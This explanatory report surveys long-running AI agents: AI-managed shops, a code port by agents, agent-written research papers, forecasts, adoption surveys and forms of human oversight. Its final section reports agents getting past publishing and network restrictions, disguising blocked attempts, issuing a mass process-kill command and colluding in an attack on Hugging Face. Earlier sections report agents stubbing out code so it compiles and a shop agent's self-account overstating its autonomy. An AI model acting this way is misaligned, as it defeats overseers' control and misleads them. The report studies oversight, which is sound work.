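In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, in charge. Luna had $100,000, a debit card and an instruction to turn the money into a profitable business. It controls the shop's banking, email, accounts, purchasing, prices and staff rotas. It chose the stock, which includes books, candles and greeting cards, and interviewed and hired the staff.

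People also contributed a good deal. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. The company helped with permits and legally employs the staff. It has also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

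Etailment reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Entrepreneur reports that it was "down $62,000" after four months, so one of the two may have confused the money left with the money lost. The shop is failing on either figure, because sales of about $4,000 a month would cover little more than half the rent, before any stock or wages. The AI cost about another $20,000, as much as the shop's total revenue.

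Luna priced a $25 book at $48, which probably added to the store's loss. But even the founders thought a profit within three months was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It's hard to tell how much of the loss Luna caused without comparing its results with those of a human manager running a similar shop on the same terms.

The way Luna handled its staff is more revealing. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One employee told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Another was late for 17 of 23 shifts and lost the job in August, which made headlines as the first time an AI had fired someone. The details in Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* are less dramatic:

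1. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it.
2. The lateness went on for months. Luna's logs show repeated warnings and extra training, although other reports describe only friendly messages.
3. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was still suitable.
4. Luna recommended "parting ways".
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

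Luna made a reasonable judgement when asked, but it hadn't noticed that a decision was due. This is an example of Ferreira's activation problem in a real business. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt, and that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

Petersson nevertheless describes this way of running a business as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Luna's account may be accurate about orders and rotas, but it leaves out the decisions that came up only because Andon Labs raised them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its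 First Human*, also doubts the company's motives and sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

### A café in Stockholm

The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona had about $21,000. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

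Mona handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the daily routine went worse. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blames the limited context window, because Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it.

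Mona eventually spent about $38,000 and made $9,000 in sales, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Andon Labs then switched it to GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders. Spending exceeded the original budget and sales combined, which came to $30,000, so Andon Labs probably put in more money. Staff also helped in ways the accounts don't show, such as buying pastries at a supermarket when Mona had failed to order any. One employee said it would have been very hard for Mona to manage without someone there to correct things.

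### Public goals in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives several agents a shared goal, a computer each and a group chat, and lets the public watch. One of its early goals, in 2025, was to choose a charity and raise money for it. The agents collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. Another goal that year was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents held an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

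People provided the donations and the audience, a volunteer hosted the event, and visitors could send the agents advice, so the totals are weak evidence of what the agents could have achieved alone. The models were also far weaker than today's.

### Porting Bun to another language

Agents have done much better on specified projects. Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had agents rewrite Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash.

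*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents were told to translate 535,496 lines of code as literally as possible without changing what the program did. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and could edit files, compile the code and run tests. About 50 workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections.

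1. Guide: Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Trial: the agents translated three files, and reviewing agents checked them against the originals and the guide.
3. Translation: the agents translated all 1,448 files. None of the code worked yet.
4. Compiling: the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents.
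5. Testing: the agents ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. Within two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and it later reached zero.

The agents hardly ever had to work out what to do next, because they worked through a list of errors and then a list of failed tests. Whenever it was unclear how the new program should behave, they could check the old one.

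Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. Early on, agents disrupted one another's work with commands that affected shared files. Later, some made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He corrected the instructions each time and left the code to the agents. The project needed an expert watching throughout, though he didn't direct the agents constantly, since nobody could have followed 1,300 new lines a minute.

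The finished version passed every test on all six platforms. It still introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. One came from a line that both checked a condition and made a necessary update. Rust drops checks of that kind from the released program, so the update was missing there but still ran in the version developers use for debugging. There is also some outside evidence that the new code works. Sumner had said that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version, and Willison (2026) found convincing signs of this in his own copy.

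Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. The agents cost around $165,000 at list prices. This doesn't give them a time horizon of three working years, because much of the port counts as thousands of short tasks under METR's rule about coherent work. For example, 16,000 errors were shared between 64 agents, an average of 250 each. Other parts did require an overall view, such as dividing the code into about 100 packages without circular dependencies.

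Bun isn't the only success. Anthropic reports that individual developers there moved ten code packages to new languages within a month. But Anthropic sells agents, so it has little reason to publicise any migrations its developers gave up on.

### Building from a specification

The agent in the 25-hour Codex run had no old program to copy, so it had to rely on the developer's specification for direction. OpenAI describes a plan in which each milestone had its own success conditions and commands for checking them. The plan also recorded decisions to keep the agent from going back and forth between two designs.

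The agent used about 13 million tokens to build a tool with live collaboration, comments and version history. Its checks would catch code that didn't build or broke a test, but were less likely to catch a confusing menu. This was a single experiment, and the developer doesn't say how often a similar run would fail.

### Research questions without a known answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a goal with much less direction. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent had to answer each question in a paper good enough for the conference,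 and the original authors then graded it.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a computer with full internet access, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and several AI reviewers to consult. They had six days. People stepped in three times: to fix a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They had several reasons:

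- The choice of data and experiments seemed arbitrary. In the paper on personas, the agent had picked the main traits by hand.
- The conclusions went beyond the evidence. After a few detection methods failed, the other agent concluded that no method of that kind could work.
- The papers added little to earlier work.
- The writing was so dense and full of qualifications that it hid what the agents had done.

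The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The problems began when those ideas failed small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its AI reviewers found many of the faults the authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in the harness's own review process. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

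Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. The agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same way. They also note that an AI Village experiment in training a model suffered from poorly chosen data.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, though they have been open about this and have released the reviews and much of the underlying record. A fairer comparison would give a human team the same six days, since the original authors worked for months. But the agents probably wouldn't have succeeded with more time, because they stopped exploring early and left money unspent.

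### Research software with a known answer

Agents have done much better at rewriting scientific software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight such projects, mostly in biology. People set the goals, the measures of success and the tests, and agents such as Codex and Claude Code did most of the programming.

One project rebuilt a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. On 10,000 yeast fragments, the old and new versions agreed more than 99.8% of the time. Another project combined 15 quality checks into one program and cut the running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to 15 minutes.

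The agents were much less reliable at judging whether the results were scientifically correct. In a statistics package, an agent inverted a control setting, so the program used 1/*x* instead of *x*, but the output looked plausible. Researchers found a separate calculation error only when they ran the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers. The leader of the quality-check project never let the models judge their own accuracy.

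The report relies on the participants' memories and acknowledges that the eight projects aren't a representative sample, so it can't show how often such projects succeed.

### Why some assignments went better

The cases differ mainly in how much the agent had to decide and how soon it could learn that it was wrong.

| Case | What the goal left open | How mistakes showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
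| Bun port | Very little | Within minutes or hours, as errors and failed tests | In use, after 19 known faults |
| Research software | How to write the code | Often in a comparison with the old program, sometimes only in special tests | Large gains in speed, with some hidden errors |
| Codex design tool | Details of the design | At each milestone | A working prototype |
| Office shop, second phase | What to sell, at what price and on what terms | In the accounts, or when a person objected | Few loss-making weeks, with much human help |
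| Andon Market | Almost everything except the premises | Over weeks or months, if anyone noticed | A loss |
| Research papers | Which ideas, data and methods to use | In repeated bad reviews | Two rejections |

Better models explain only part of the pattern. The office shop used much older models than the Bun port did. But Anthropic's developers used Claude Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5 for their successful migrations, and Opus 4.8 is also the model that failed at research.

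Fast feedback isn't enough either. The research agents received bad reviews throughout their runs, but being told that an idea is uninteresting doesn't identify a line to change, as a failed test does. The agents were good at repairing specific faults but poor at recognising that they should abandon the whole approach.

The amount of human help is the hardest thing to compare. Kirgis and colleagues documented every intervention. Sumner describes his role clearly but doesn't count his corrections, and the shops' staff fixed many mistakes that no one wrote down. Unrecorded fixes, such as a shop assistant buying missing bread, make the agent look more capable than it is.

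## What experts, firms and workers report and expect

Well-informed people disagree about what agents can do now, how fast that is changing, and how much autonomy firms will give them. Someone could think that agents can already run a shop and still expect owners to approve every order for another ten years. Surveys are useful evidence of how firms behave but much weaker evidence of what agents can do, because few respondents have tested an agent's limits.

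### What agents can do now

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that Karpathy's standard was demanding, since by an agent he meant something like an employee or intern one would hire. According to Fortune (2025), Karpathy thought agents lacked intelligence, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't use a computer properly, and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to solve. In another Fortune report, he warned that many companies were exaggerating what agents could do.

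Karpathy soon changed his mind about programming. By December he felt further behind as a programmer than ever, and by March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). In October 2026, he claimed that advanced AI could do some technical work in weeks that would once have taken leading experts years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he also thinks most professionals still get only a modest benefit from AI. He guesses that about 20 million people use the best public models for professional work, and that only about 5,000 have access to the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

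Karpathy has worked for Anthropic, which sells agents, since May 2026. The change began months earlier, so the job can't fully explain it. But if only 5,000 people can use the systems he describes, almost nobody else can check his claims about them.

Karpathy finds the gains clearest where work has definite goals, tools and results that someone can check, according to ilsoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*. His 2025 objections are now much weaker against the claim that agents can finish long tasks, because agents have become much better at using computers, as the OSWorld scores show. The objections have weakened less against the claim that agents can hold a role, because memory is still a problem and caused trouble for the agents running Andon Labs' shop and café.

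Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, still says that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He told an audience in Paris this in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He wants to build "world models", which would learn how the physical world works and predict how it will change.

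LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported at the end of November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is at most 90 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

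A four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation compares raw quantities of data, but most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a second earlier. Today's agents also learn through reinforcement learning, not just from text. Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, an agent might not need it to order stock and pay invoices for a year. He also has a commercial interest in the question. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI.

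### How fast agents are improving

The companies that build agents expect rapid progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has extrapolated from recent trends that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

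Their main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. From METR's estimates, they calculate that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own ratings of how much work Claude does.

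OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also describes critics' doubts about METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and during the project Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job, which the co-author declined. This is all reason not to base a forecast for the whole industry on one company, though it doesn't show that METR was wrong.

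The AI Futures Project had already begun to rely less on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to estimate "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they track how long the uplift minus 1 takes to double.

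For example, suppose the uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in six months. The part due to AI has doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4. If that part keeps doubling every six months, the uplift will reach 1.8 six months later and 2.6 six months after that. Uplift has the advantage over a benchmark of measuring help with real work, but engineers may overestimate their speedup. They could also reach an uplift of 2.6 with a person still directing every agent.

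Other observers expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Naam puts more trust in company data on real work, where the tasks that agents handle reliably are much shorter than the forecasts imply.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, partly because it is unreliable. Narayanan (2026) still holds this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but makes an exception for a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement. Much of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore about whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development. They could agree about what current agents can do and still have very different expectations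 for 2027.

### Whether firms will let agents work alone

Narayanan also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even after AI surpassed human researchers, a shop owner would still have to decide whether to let an agent sign contracts.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey asked how widely each respondent's organisation used agents, which it defined as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

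| Respondents reporting that | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their large firm (revenue of at least $1 billion) is scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| Their smaller firm is scaling agents | 22% | 22% |
| AI has contributed to their organisation's operating profit | About 37% | 37% |

"Scaling" means that a firm has moved beyond experiments and pilot projects in at least one part of its business. A firm can report scaling agents even if its staff check every result, so the answer doesn't show how much the agents do without approval. Scaling is also uncommon within any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, the highest figure for any function, and 3% in manufacturing.

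The profit figure covers all AI, so it doesn't show how agents alone affect profit. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but people can save time without their employer earning more. About one in five reported that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Among the 6% of respondents who reported the greatest financial benefit, nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that adoption takes time, because redesigning a workflow is slower than buying a new model. It doesn't prove that the redesign caused the gains, since well-run firms may be better both at redesigning workflows and at profiting from AI. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this finding, because it advises companies on this kind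 of change.

Firms with access to similar models can differ widely in how much they let AI do. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an essay written after Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's scale, argues that this result alone won't persuade American companies to hand over control. An engineer at Amp, which sells a coding agent, writes in *Joy & Curiosity #105* that Amp's agent can release software to customers, watch for problems, send emails and grant credits, though it can't write to the database. Engineers elsewhere tell him they have to wait for approval of even small fixes, or can spend only $50 a week on AI. He expects the other companies to catch up, but Amp would profit if they did.

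Many workers also want to stay involved. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks done on computers. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them if it could do so completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks but reached 4 for only about 7%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

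Workers also rated how much human involvement each task would need, from none to "essential". The middle level, which Shao and colleagues call an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 occupations. Only editors mostly considered human involvement essential. A panel of 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, the experts most often judged that AI could handle a task alone.

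Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively. They interpret the ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but a worker who chose a high level may have doubted that AI could do the job. Of the 28% of workers who expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or ability. Workers who had such doubts might answer differently now that agents are more capable, but those who enjoy a task or fear losing their job may be no more willing to hand the task to a better agent.

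### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some earlier forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed his expectations in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and thezvi reports a later forecast by Greenblatt in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

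| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% | Too fast |
| Greenblatt: a 50% time horizon of 8 hours was a real possibility by August 2025 | METR first estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 | Too fast |
| McKinsey's 2025 survey: 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year | 14% reported a reduction in 2026 | Too fast |
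| Greenblatt: AI research would speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR estimated about 1.9 times at Anthropic | Too slow, if METR is right |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November | METR's estimates imply about 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too slow, if METR is right |

Greenblatt considered an 8-hour horizon a serious possibility but did not firmly predict it, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours about six months later. Both "too slow" verdicts depend on a report from which Anthropic removed the most important evidence. The McKinsey result does not depend on an estimate of AI's abilities, and it suggests that firms change more slowly than their staff expect. Even so, 39% of respondents in 2026 expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year.

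Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades mainly measure progress on benchmarks and other published figures. Naam thinks the scenario is most mistaken about ordinary research work, which those grades mostly leave out.

The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario was published. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

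The new date may well change again, since a single report can move the median forecast by three years. Forecasters should still change their minds when they learn something new, and this group has been unusually open about its mistakes.

Companies that sell agents have better inside information than most forecasters, but they also have more to gain from optimism, which can attract customers and investors. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, tries to make it precise enough to test, and judges it unlikely to come true. Anthropic's own figures for August 2026 show that people still supervised every research task Claude led.

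## What longer autonomy does to human oversight

Oversight means being able to understand, check, correct and stop what an agent does. This gets harder as agents work for longer with less direction. A short instruction leaves more for the agent to interpret, a long run contains more actions between checks, and agents working in parallel produce more work than a single person can review.

### Why there is more to check

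An agent told to "reorder milk when fewer than 20 cartons are left" has almost nothing to interpret. But the instruction "run this small shop at a profit" leaves open whether the agent may drop a supplier, borrow money or cut an employee's hours. If the agent cuts the hours, the owner has to decide whether she would have wanted that, because her instruction doesn't cover it, and perhaps she does so only after the employee has complained.

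In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI asks its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to seek clarification when they need it. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, users can now override the rule about controlling and reporting side effects. That may change little in practice, but a user who overrides the rule loses one source of information about what the agent did.

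The length of a run matters because mistakes build on one another. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 20 actions between checks if its owner checks every ten minutes. If she first checks after eight hours, it has taken 960 actions, and many of them may depend on something it misread at the start.

Parallel agents multiply the work again. At OpenAI's October rate of 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day, reviewing 5% of the activity at normal speed would take

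5.7 × 8 hours × 0.05 ≈ 2.3 hours

This check would take the researcher more than a quarter of an eight-hour day and leave over 43 of the agents' 46 hours unchecked. At August's rate of 3.1 agent-workdays, it would have taken about an hour and a quarter.

A random sample of 5% is also unlikely to include a rare problem. If an agent sends one improper email during a run, the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing it. The agent would have to send 14 for the reviewer to have an even chance of seeing at least one, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

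Reviewers can improve on this by looking first at payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They can also skip the hours an agent spent waiting for a program to finish. But an agent can write code in a minute that takes a person half an hour to understand, so a 5% check could take much more or much less than 2.3 hours.

Oversight is also harder when agents work together, because a fault may show only in the messages they send one another. Four agents form six pairs that could exchange messages, and 16 agents form 120. Someone who reads each agent's log separately could miss a plan that is spread across several logs.

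### Five forms of oversight

People can check an agent before it acts, while it works or after it finishes. They can also limit what it is able to do.

| Form of oversight | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Plainly harmful actions, before they happen | Harm from a series of acceptable actions, and anything a person approves out of habit | Constant interruption |
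| Approval at milestones | A bad plan, before more work depends on it | Irreversible actions between milestones | Delay, and time to read each stage |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Suspicious patterns across a whole run | Behaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise | Computing power and false alarms |
| Checking results afterwards | Faults in the finished work | Side effects, and harm that has already happened | Expert time |
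| Limits on access | Anything that requires access the agent lacks | Misuse of the access it has, and faults in the limits | Lost usefulness |

Approving every action is practical when an agent takes a dozen. At ten seconds each, approving 960 would take two hours and 40 minutes, and people soon look for a way to avoid it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which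 may be a better use of their attention.

People are also bad at spotting rare problems. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for a tool in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a request for permission is a different task from searching an image, so these percentages won't apply. But an owner who has approved 300 harmless requests in a row is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a tool.

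Even a perfectly attentive owner could miss harm that no single action reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives this as its main argument against relying on approval of single actions. In the shop, an agent might ask on Monday to update a supplier's bank details and on Thursday to pay the supplier's invoice. Each request is ordinary, but together they could send the money to a fraudster.

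Milestones let a person judge a larger piece of work at once. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide advises developers to tell the model what outcome to complete and which decisions need the user's input. Between those decisions, the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and keep working. It should ask when the scope changes substantially, when it is stuck, and before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Developers can also give it a tool for asking questions while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answers.

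An agent that asks for approval only when a decision is irreversible or outside its assignment spends less time waiting, but it has to recognise those decisions. If it treats a discount as routine, it won't ask about it, even if the owner would have wanted to know. The owner can avoid some of this risk by listing in advance the decisions she wants to approve, though she can list only those she thinks of.

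A monitor is usually another AI model that reads what the agent does. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is working outside the user's instructions, such as by opening sensitive information without authorisation, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the company has added a system for long sessions and training runs that checks every token the model produces and passes on anything worrying. Such monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, according to a secondary report, Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

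False alarms also take up people's time. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Reviewers would find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve, and might well start to dismiss alarms out of habit, as they do with requests for permission.

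Checking results afterwards is the form of oversight most like ordinary management. It takes skill, because work that looks finished can hide mistakes, and a confident answer from a machine can mislead the person checking it. In an experiment published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

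Limits on access keep working when nobody is watching. An agent with a $500 card can't lose $5,000, and one that can only read the customer database can't delete it. But an agent with no internet connection can't look for a cheaper supplier, so the limits also make it less useful. Software limits may contain faults, and a persistent agent has more time to come across them.

Combining forms of oversight helps most when they fail for different reasons. If an approver misses 30% of harmful actions, a monitor misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 3% of harmful actions. If both rely on the agent's own description of its actions, one misleading description could cause both to miss a harmful action.

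### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI described its staff's experience with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

In one case, an agent was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but the challenge's rules asked entrants to post them on GitHub. The agent followed the challenge's rules and spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it from publishing outside the company. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the agent's method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

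In another case, an agent tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, the agent disguised its next attempt and said so in its messages and reasoning. A person reading along could have stopped it, but a control that looked at each action in isolation would have been less likely to.

OpenAI paused use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of what their agents were doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

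It gives no figures for the replay, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The company judged all the misses to be low severity, but one seems more serious. An agent whose commands had stopped responding issued an instruction that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The instruction failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. According to its later technical report, it found on the same day that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents.

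METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. So the agents were pursuing something close to their assigned goal, by means nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as a reason for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI says its staff's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the incident. Agents' running time at the company grew far more quickly, so software will probably have to do most of the extra checking.

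Human overseers need to stop an agent quickly as well as detect problems quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent acting every 30 seconds would take about 300 actions in that time. OpenAI then suspended training and tool use for its most capable models, and has since resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

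The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar tendency in simulations. It gave agents a cybersecurity task and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the task's scope by tampering with software that other organisations rely on. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity filters for the test, and no real system was at risk.

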